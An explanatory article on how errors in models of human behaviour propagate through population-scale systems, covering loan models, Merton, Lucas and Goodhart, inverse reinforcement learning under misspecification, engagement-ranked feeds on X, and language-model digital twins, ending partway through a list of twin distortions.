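# How errors in models of human behaviour spread when a system acts on whole populations

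## Systems that act on many people through a model of their behaviour

Lenders, benefit agencies, police forces, recommendation feeds and AI assistants all use models of how people behave or what they want to choose actions for large numbers of people. A bank estimates who will repay, a feed estimates who will click, and a police force estimates where people will commit crimes and sends patrols there. Economists, sociologists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied what happens when such a model is wrong. An error in a lender's model reaches every applicant the model scores, while a loan officer's bad guess affects only one. The model's error can also change what those applicants do next and what the lender later learns about them.

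### The parts of the system

Such a system has five parts. The behavioural model represents how people act, respond or choose, and can be an equation, a trained predictor or a simulated person. The objective is what the operator wants, such as profit, satisfied readers or fewer burglaries. Operators can seldom measure the objective directly, so they often use a proxy, a measurable quantity such as clicks or cost that stands in for it. The decision rule turns the model's output into an action for each person, and the population is everyone the system acts on. The fifth part is the data that come back, such as repayments, clicks, arrests and complaints, which the operator uses to judge the system and train the next model. If the system's outputs change its later inputs, it contains a feedback loop.

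*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a simple lender. Its model predicts an applicant's probability of default from their financial features, and its decision rule grants the loan if that probability is below a threshold set by the lender's objective. Suppose a loan earns the bank $1,000 if the borrower repays and costs it $9,000 if the borrower defaults. Lending at default probability p then earns 1,000(1 − p) − 9,000p on average, which is positive only when p is below 10%. If an applicant has a true risk of 12% and a predicted risk of 9%, the bank grants the loan and loses $200 on average. If an applicant has a true risk of 2% and a predicted risk of 5%, the three-point error is the same size but loses the bank nothing, because it would have granted the loan with a correct prediction too.

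The feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a more elaborate case. The company published much of its ranking code in March 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes as the first time a major platform had released its engagement formula. According to Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts for each request, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows, and a simple model narrows the pool. A neural network then predicts the probability of each action the user might take on a post, such as replying, reposting or liking. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight (13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost, 0.5 for a like) and ranks the posts by the sum.

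As Li and Gao point out, the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. X published a new version in January 2026 with an updated prediction model and the same additive form, and the weights it released that August cut the reply weight to 5.0. Two invented posts show how much can hang on that number, if the other two weights stay where they were:

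| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 2% | 2% | 10% | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Post B | 0.4% | 5% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Changing the weight moves Post B above Post A, although no prediction about the reader has changed. A feed can therefore predict behaviour perfectly and still serve its readers badly if its score is a poor proxy for what they want. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports some evidence of this from an earlier comparison of the same users' engagement-ranked and chronological feeds. The ranked feeds contained more emotional content and more hostility towards opposing groups, which the users did not necessarily say they preferred.

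### Random and systematic error

Whether an error matters across a population depends heavily on whether it is in the same direction in many cases. Random errors fall on both sides of the truth and tend to cancel out, but systematic errors do not average out as the number of cases grows.

The arithmetic is short. For each person, take the outcome minus the prediction. Let this error have average b, the bias, and let it vary around b with variance σ², independently from person to person. Over n people the average error equals b plus the average of n independent deviations. Squaring that sum and taking its expected value removes the cross term, because the deviations average zero, and leaves

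mean squared error = b² + σ²/n.

The second term shrinks as n grows. The first does not contain n at all.

Suppose the lender approves 100,000 people, each with a true default risk of 8%, and its model predicts 7% for each of them. The bias is 0.01, so b² is 0.0001. A single loan either defaults or does not, so its variance is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. For one loan, the bias accounts for about 0.14% of the mean squared error, and nobody looking at individual cases would notice it. For the average over 736 loans, the squared bias and the variance are equal. Over 100,000 loans, the variance falls to 0.0000007 and the bias accounts for more than 99% of the mean squared error.

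The lender forecasts 7,000 defaults and a profit of $30 million, but gets about 8,000 defaults (give or take 86) and a profit of about $20 million (give or take less than $1 million). Averaging over many borrowers removes nearly all the noise but does not reduce the bias in the forecast.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not correct bias caused by misspecification, a mismatch between the form the model assumes and how people really behave. If a model assumes that risk falls in a straight line as income rises, but the true relation is a curve, it will misjudge people at the ends of the income range. With a larger sample, the model only estimates the wrong line more precisely.

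Noise that cancels out in the lender's accounts does not cancel out for the applicants, because a person the bank refuses by mistake gains nothing from someone else's mistaken approval. The formula also assumes that borrowers' outcomes are independent. If any two borrowers' outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance term becomes σ²[1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)], which levels off near ρσ² as n grows. With a correlation of only 0.01, from a recession that affects everyone slightly, the typical swing in the example rises from 86 defaults to about 2,700, which is larger than the effect of the bias. A shared shock is still random, since it can fall either way from year to year, but lending to more people does not average it out.

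### Where an error grows or shrinks

An error of one percentage point in the model can change outcomes by more or less than one percentage point. Four places in the system can each enlarge or reduce the error.

Errors in the model first have an effect when the system chooses an action. If a lender approves everyone whose predicted risk is below a threshold, an error changes the decision only when it moves an applicant across that threshold, so many errors have no effect. A lender that can fund only 1,000 loans, and picks the 1,000 applicants with the lowest predicted risk out of 100,000, is more exposed to error because it selects partly for people who are safe and partly for people whose risk the model underestimates.

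Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two ways in which people's responses can disrupt the lender's model. A high predicted risk can lead to a higher interest rate, which itself makes default more likely, and customers can change their payment patterns to suit the model. Computer scientists call such cases performative prediction, in which deploying the model changes the population or outcome being predicted. Responses can also correct a mistake, as when an applicant contests a wrong score and produces better documents.

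Retraining on loan outcomes can correct a lender's underestimates of risk while leaving its overestimates in place. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, note that lending decisions can leave a lender with future data on approved loans only. This is a case of selective labels, meaning outcomes observed only for the people or places the system chose. If the model underestimates someone's risk, the lender approves the loan, sees the default and can retrain the model. If it overestimates the risk, the lender refuses the loan and never finds out whether the person would have repaid it.

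Errors also spread across people. In another example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a navigation system recommends a small road after a concert. The advice would be fine for one driver, but the road will jam if enough drivers follow it. Using a variety of models can limit the spread of errors. When several lenders use different models with unrelated errors, an applicant wrongly refused by one can borrow from another. If they all shared a single model, they would all wrongly refuse the same applicant.

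### Three older accounts of acting on a model of people

Social scientists described parts of this process long before predictive models were trained on clicks. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton defined the term as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Others later rediscovered the idea, and the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists names they gave it, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

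Merton's other main case is closer to a decision rule. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers, whom they regarded as strikebreakers. Exclusion from unions and many jobs left those workers with little choice but to take work from employers facing strikes, and the unionists then cited the strikebreaking as proof that they had been right. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted Black workers.

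Errors are also harder to measure when a prediction changes the behaviour it predicts. For example, a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk might predict that 12% of a group will default, when only 8% would at the ordinary rate. It charges the group more, which pushes actual defaults up to 11%. The lender's records now show an error of one point instead of four, so the model looks more accurate than it was, but only because three more borrowers in every hundred have defaulted. Merton called this result a "reign of error", because whoever made the prediction can point to events as confirmation.

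He also mentioned the opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because it changes people's behaviour. In a medical example from Fybish and Susnjak, a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The prediction is then recorded as wrong, even though the system did its job.

Merton thought institutions could break the loop. American bank suspensions averaged 635 a year in the 1920s and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash, then 28 a year in the twelve years after the government set up deposit insurance. Insured depositors have little reason to join a bank run, but Congress passed other banking laws in the same period, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of insurance.

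The Lucas critique is an objection to how governments used statistical models of the economy to predict the effects of a change in policy. The economist Robert Lucas made it in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The standard method treated next year's economy as a function F(y, x, θ, ε) of its present state y, the policy x, behavioural parameters θ and random shocks ε. Analysts estimated θ from past data and held it fixed while simulating different policies. But θ summarises decisions that people made while expecting a certain policy. It should therefore be written as θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule, because people behave differently when the rule changes.

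His best-known case is the trade-off between inflation and output. In a simple version of his model, output exceeds its trend by s × (actual inflation − expected inflation), because sellers partly mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods. If s is 0.5 and inflation averages 2%, as everyone expects, then output rises 1% above trend in a year when inflation reaches 4%. A statistician will find a reliable relation between inflation and output. But if a government then holds inflation at 4% permanently, people come to expect 4% and output returns to its trend.

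Lucas also showed that the same policy measure can have very different effects under different rules. With plausible figures for capital costs and depreciation, an investment tax credit that firms know is temporary stimulates about seven times as much investment as one they expect to last, because firms hurry to use the temporary credit before it expires.

Lucas argued that a model can track the economy well over the next few quarters, especially if forecasters keep adjusting it to recent errors, and still give no useful guide to a policy nobody has tried. The same problem affects anyone running a system on a population. For example, a lender's excellent accuracy under its present rule is weak evidence about what borrowers will do under a different one. Lucas thought people's responses could be forecast when the authorities announced a stable rule that people understood, so policy makers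 must take the public "into their confidence".

How much people understand is open to dispute. In *Whither Now?*, the British economist Charles Goodhart (1997) accepted that people do not make the same systematic mistake for ever, but thought it ridiculous to suppose that everyone knows the true model of the economy. He argued that people learn from one another and so often move in herds. This objection weakens precise forecasts of how people will respond more than it weakens the critique itself, which depends only on expectations about policy affecting behaviour.

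Goodhart's law came from his experience at the Bank of England. Around 1970 he helped to estimate how much money the public would hold at given incomes and interest rates, and the relation looked stable. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years, the equation for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, had broken down. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the failure to the change of regime, which had led banks to compete for deposits by offering much higher interest rates. The equation for narrow money held up over the same period, which fits his account, since the competition was over interest-bearing deposits. He also noticed that in most developed countries the relation that failed worst was the one for the measure the central bank had chosen to monitor.

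He turned this into a joking footnote in a 1975 conference paper, which he later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, in which any pattern that statisticians have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, is broader and suggests cheating. It fits well the families who buy books because a model treats books at home as a sign of a promising student, but not the drivers on the jammed side road, who, as Kehrenberg and colleagues observe, were not trying to influence a measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways in which pressure on a metric can become useless or harmful. Some require no reaction from people,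 because choosing the highest score is enough if the score contains error.

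## Inferring what people want from what they do

People who design systems for many users seldom ask them what they want. A feed records what its users click, watch and reply to, and its designers treat those choices as evidence of preferences. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences" and those people report when asked "stated preferences". Inverse reinforcement learning, a more general method from computer science, searches for a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that would explain a person's observed actions.

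Inferring people's preferences from their actions requires a behavioural model, because an action is evidence of a preference only under some assumption about how preferences lead to actions. A wrong assumption gives the system a wrong objective for everyone it serves.

### The Boltzmann model

Most work in this field uses a behavioural model known as Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality. It assumes that people usually choose what is best for them but make random mistakes, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If option a has value Q(a), the probability of choosing it rises exponentially with that value:

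P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available options b. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best. In a sequence of decisions, Q(a) also includes later rewards, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

With only two options, A and B, an observer can run the formula backwards and get the difference in value from the choices:

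Q(A) − Q(B) = (1/β) × ln[P(A)/P(B)].

Suppose an app offers someone a choice between a funny clip and a language lesson every evening, and the person picks the clip on 69% of evenings. With β = 1, the designers conclude that the clip is worth ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.8, more to this person than the lesson, and they have the app offer more clips.

A short-sighted person would produce the same figure. Suppose the clip is worth 2 now and the lesson is worth 4 later. On reflection, this person would count the later benefit at 90% of its full value, so the lesson would be worth 3.6, or 1.6 more than the clip. In the evening, they count it at only 30%, or 1.2, and so choose as if the clip were better by 0.8. If the designers know the clip is worth 2 and assume the person is counting the later benefit at 90%, they will calculate that the lesson is worth 1.33 instead of 4.

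Habit could also explain the data. Suppose the person slightly prefers the lesson, by 0.5, but opens the clip automatically on half of all evenings and thinks about the choice on the other half. When they think about it, they pick the clip 38% of the time, so the clip's overall share is again 69%. Recording more evenings would not help the designers, because the error is systematic.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

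Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity is completely general. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where the reward function R represents what the person wants and the planner p represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), a complete rule for what the person does in each situation.

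The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any preferences. More observation cannot help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

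Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by favouring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and found that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person is perfectly rational, and wants only to do exactly what they are doing at each moment.
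- The person is perfectly irrational, hates everything they do, and always picks what they hate most.

A sensible account of someone's biases takes more code than any of these, because the program has to spell out the biases. It also has a counterpart of about the same length, with the opposite reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of its goal. For example, the same choices could come from someone who loves clips and chooses well or someone who hates clips and chooses badly, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

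The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the first theorem. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that their result holds for any reasonable language.

The follow-up essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two physical theories are interchangeable in practice if they make identical predictions. Accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour without being interchangeable, because an assistant trying to help would do opposite things depending on which one it used.

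Closing the gap takes what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a claim about what people want or how they go wrong that observation cannot supply. One example is that someone's considered judgement counts for more than their impulsive click. People regularly call each other irrational and often agree about it, which the two researchers take as a sign that humans share many such assumptions. The designers of a feed also make one, knowingly or not, when they treat a click as showing what the user wants.

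### How accurate the behavioural model must be

In practice, researchers pick a behavioural model they know is imperfect and hope it is accurate enough to infer what people want. They disagree about whether an approximately correct model is sufficient.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one result on each side. In their setting, a list of numbers θ, with true values θ*, describes the reward function. The person follows the policy π*, while the algorithm assumes the policy π̃ and picks the parameters θ̃ that make the recorded actions most likely under π̃. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(π*‖π̃), which averages log(π*/π̃) over the person's actions and is zero when the two policies agree.

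The bad news applies whenever actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any ε > 0, there is a true policy π* that satisfies

D(π*‖π̃) < ε in every situation, but ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × (the largest possible squared error).

A model of human behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a very wrong inference about what people want. This holds even if every recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take, so the error doesn't come from unlucky data.

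In Hong and colleagues' simplest example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether the person prefers low or high numbers. The only recorded choice is 1, so the algorithm infers a strong preference for high numbers. In fact, the person prefers low numbers but hugely overvalues a tiny interval around 1. This quirk barely affects the person's overall behaviour because the interval is so narrow, but it explains the one recorded choice. The researchers consider such cases unlikely because the quirk has to occur exactly at the recorded actions.

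The good news needs an extra condition, strong log-concavity. If you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. An action that has started to become less likely as a parameter rises can then never become more likely again. If both the true and the assumed policy meet this condition,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of D(π*‖π̃),

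where the left side averages over possible datasets and the right side over the situations the person actually encounters. The squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model tightens the guarantee.

The strength of the guarantee depends on c. In the example of the clip and the lesson, the curve bends at a rate of P(A) × P(B), which is about 0.2 when the person picks the clip 69% of the time and 0.01 when they pick it 99% of the time. With a divergence of 0.01, the typical error in the inferred difference is at most about 0.3 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. The second limit is larger than the difference of 0.8 that the designers were trying to measure. The condition can also fail outright, as in a small navigation problem from Hong and colleagues where going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in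 between.

Their experiments support the optimistic side. In a simulated grid, a traveller could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and the algorithm had to infer the value of the goal. Making the traveller more short-sighted made the inference worse, but only gradually. The researchers also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, in which the players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model moved closer to how these people played, the algorithm inferred the landing pad's location more accurately.

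Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions treated as lists of numbers. For any reward function R, 0.001R and −0.001R are very close but rank all policies in opposite orders, while R and 1,000R are far apart but rank them identically. Skalse and Abate also point out that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, whereas Hong and colleagues assume a single best fit. They call strong log-concavity "rather opaque".

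Their own distance measure, d, compares how two reward functions rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the reward functions are unrelated. When d is small, a system loses little by optimising one instead of the other.

They write f(R) for the policy that a behavioural model f predicts from the reward function R. If f is continuous, as the Boltzmann model is, then for any δ > 0 and any ε < 1 there are reward functions R₁ and R₂ with

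‖f(R₁) − f(R₂)‖ ≤ δ but d(R₁, R₂) > ε.

Two people with nearly opposite preferences can behave almost identically, and the slightest error in the model can lead an algorithm to confuse them. The obvious case is two people who barely care: one with a faint preference for clips might choose them 50.1% of the time, and one with a faint preference for lessons 49.9%. Confusing these two would do neither much harm. But requiring reward functions to be large does not fix the problem, because large values in a reward function can cancel out and leave only a faint preference between policies.

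Skalse and Abate's result on discounting is more surprising. Suppose a person discounts with factor γ₂ but the algorithm assumes γ₁. The algorithm then finds a reward function R̂ that would produce the person's behaviour under γ₁, so that f_γ₁(R̂) = f_γ₂(R*), where R* is the true reward function. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, however close they are, R̂ is not guaranteed to satisfy d(R̂, R*) ≤ ε for any ε below 0.5. The theorem covers every standard model with exponential discounting, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. They prove the same for an algorithm that is slightly wrong about where people's actions lead.

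A numerical version of their example shows how this happens. A person can go straight to a destination or make a detour in two steps, and prefers the detour by 1 point. The person's discount factor is 0.90, but the algorithm assumes 0.91. A second reward function adds −910 points to the first step of the detour and +1,000 to the second. At a factor of 0.91 these amounts cancel out, since 0.91 × 1,000 = 910, so the algorithm can't rule out this reward function from the data. At the person's real factor they come to −910 + 900 = −10, which outweighs the 1-point preference. An assistant that adopted this reward function and planned with the correct factor would steer the person away from the detour.

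A wrong value of β is comparatively harmless. If the app's designers assumed β = 2 instead of 1, they would infer a difference of 0.4 instead of 0.8, but they would still rank the clip higher.

Hong and colleagues have a bound for misstated discounting too. If there are |A| possible actions and no reward is larger than R_max, then

average of D(π*‖π̃) ≤ 2|A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)],

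where γ̃ is the assumed factor and γ* the true one. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and factors of 0.91 and 0.90, the right side is 4.4. That is a very weak guarantee, given that the divergence between someone who flips a coin and a model that expects them to pick one option 99% of the time is only 1.6. With rewards of up to 1,000, as in the example of the detour, the limit rises to about 4,400.

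The two papers therefore do not contradict each other. The linear bound becomes useless when rewards are large, which is where the detour example goes wrong. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the algorithm had only one number to infer, so it could not infer large amounts that cancel out. A reward function with many free parameters can contain such amounts, so the experiments are weak reassurance about systems that use one.

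Skalse and Abate analyse the worst case, in which a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. They do not estimate how often an algorithm would land on such a pair, and they accept that excluding implausible reward functions in advance might avoid some of their results, provided the true one is kept. Hong and colleagues leave open how often strong log-concavity holds for real people, and warn that anyone who relies on their bound when it fails could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

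### Better models and other kinds of data

Researchers have tried several ways to improve the inference. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) review attempts to build known human biases into the behavioural model, including an experimental study by Chan and colleagues that found large errors when the model was wrong and smaller errors as it improved. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead, but ran into serious practical difficulties. Watching people in several environments can also rule out some reward functions, but only if the behavioural model is right.

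Preferences that shift over time are a particular problem. The theorems on discounting assume that each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, but much psychological research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so that value drops steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Suppose someone values a reward of r points in d days at r/(1 + d), and can choose between 50 points in ten days and 80 in twelve. Today these are worth 4.5 and 6.2, so the person prefers to wait for the 80. Ten days later, the 50 is available at once and the 80 is worth only 27, so the person takes the 50.

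A person may choose the larger, later of two rewards when both are far off, then switch to the smaller, sooner one when it is close, even though only the date has changed. An algorithm that assumes a constant discount factor cannot reproduce both choices without treating one as a mistake, and someone has to decide which. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem on discount factors extends to people who choose this way.

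### When longer sessions mean happier users

Measuring engagement, meaning clicks, replies and time spent, is the most widespread use of revealed preference. Engagement is a proxy for what users want, just as past medical spending can be a proxy for how ill someone is. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) analyses a platform whose operators want to benefit users and take longer sessions as a sign of success. It compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

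In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item in the feed, there is a probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", that the impulsive side carries on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and its interest continues after each item with probability q. For each item, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

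The user's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them brings a net benefit of v − W. After that, impulse keeps the user going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two phases gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

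| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more moreish | 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that records only session length cannot distinguish the second row from the third, although users gain in one case and lose in the other. If it keeps increasing moreishness because sessions keep getting longer, it reaches the last row, where another small increase makes users quit. Its staff would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

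Longer sessions are not always a bad sign, even when the content is moreish, since moreish content can also be more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising users' benefit if no content is very moreish and all items have roughly the same value. They also point out that engagement can mislead even without impulsiveness, because a long series of instructional videos can keep people watching when a short one would have taught them the same thing.

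Even a small survey could help the platform find out which situation it is in. If asked, users in the third row would say they wanted to watch 5 items on average, but they watch 8. The gap of 3 equals p/(1 − p), so p = 0.75. Reducing this gap to zero would be a poor goal in itself, because the gap would also be zero if nobody used the platform.

The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. Many people would agree, but this is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. The model also keeps users' tastes fixed, so it leaves out addiction, in which past use changes how much someone enjoys the next item, and the possibility that a feed changes what its users want.

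### Stated preferences on Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

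For every tweet, participants said which emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They reported the differences between the two sets of tweets in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological set:

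| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with chronological tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the opposing political group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing group | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

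Overall, the ranking did slightly better than a chronological list at giving people tweets they wanted, so engagement was of some use as a guide. For political tweets, the ranking did worse. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so judging it by time spent gives a different result on politics from judging it by stated preferences.

Comparing the two sets of tweets for the same person largely controls for whom that person chose to follow, which earlier studies of emotional posts often failed to do. But the study covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Rating about twenty tweets in a row is also different from scrolling past them. The ranking could also have influenced the chronological tweets, because people tend to follow accounts the feed has shown them.

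Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much that person had said they wanted to see them. The new top ten were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's selection. But most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore have drawbacks for public debate, even if people describe their preferences correctly. With so few tweets per person, the researchers could not test whether people would welcome polite tweets from their opponents.

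Economists have often distrusted stated preferences, because people may give answers that sound good or that do not predict what they do. In the journal version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue that platforms can combine evidence from what people say with evidence from what they do. They cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in their rankings and that this can help keep users. But survey answers are much scarcer than clicks and therefore harder to predict, and engagement still dominates the rankings.

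More recent work on X points to a specific flaw in how the feed algorithm interprets behaviour. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to those users. They compared each person's ranking of the values with the rankings implied by the posts, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

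Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, X's ranking tended to promote those expressing values the user cared less about, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive. This does not prove that the feed served people badly, since someone might want to read views they reject.

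Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, which is consistent with people often replying to a post to argue with it. In its 2023 weights, X counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like. A user who argues with a post could therefore receive more posts of the same kind, argue with those too, and appear to like them more and more.

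The evidence for this loop is still thin. It comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, mostly likes and reposts with a small share of replies, and nobody has yet tested the mechanism in an experiment. Other people's reactions also affect what a user sees. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, found that in early 2023 the ranking showed tweets with no likes 88% less than a neutral baseline would have. However, they counted the likes weeks after the tweets were posted, so some of those tweets may have had no likes because the ranking had hidden them.

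X cut the weight of replies in August 2026, which should weaken any loop of the kind that Epstein and colleagues describe. The cut would not remove such a loop, because a predicted reply still raises a post's score, whether the user is likely to agree with the post or attack it.

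## Language models as stand-ins for people

An operator can model people's behaviour by having a language model simulate them, rather than by fitting an equation to their choices. A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text consists of people arguing, complaining and asking for help, so the model can produce plausible replies in the voice of a particular person.

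A benefit agency might ask thousands of simulated claimants how they would respond to a new form, and use the answers to decide whether to introduce it. The developer of an AI assistant might test or train it on simulated users because conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect.

The simplest way to create a simulated person is to prompt a language model with an instruction such as "answer as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio". A digital twin imitates one real individual, so its prompt also contains that individual's past answers or an interview transcript. To forecast how a population will respond, the operator creates many twins and adds up their answers. The other method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on records of what people said. Developers use both methods to build user simulators, which write the user's side of a conversation with an assistant.

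### Digital twins and their originals

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared digital twins with the people they copy. The team, led from Columbia University, ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, all registered in advance. The 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers gave each person's answers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to create a twin, then asked the person and the twin the same new questions, such as whether they would share a certain news article.

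They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high if the people who gave higher answers have twins that did too.

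| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts did not significantly change accuracy, but it improved the correlation. For example, two people with similar demographics might rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins based on everything might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off in both cases, but only the second pair is in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

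People are also hard to predict with other methods. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same personal data plus up to 650 other participants' answers to the question being predicted, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins were given nobody's answers to that question, yet they matched the model's performance when it was trained on about 180 participants. Although the twins are poor copies of individuals, they provide some information that an operator would otherwise have to pay to collect.

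The researchers then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions:

- Twins differ from one another too little. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Twins rely on stereotypes. Their answers were closer to those of twins based only on demographics (an average gap of 0.132 of the scale) than to those of the real person (0.252).
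- Twins represent some groups better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
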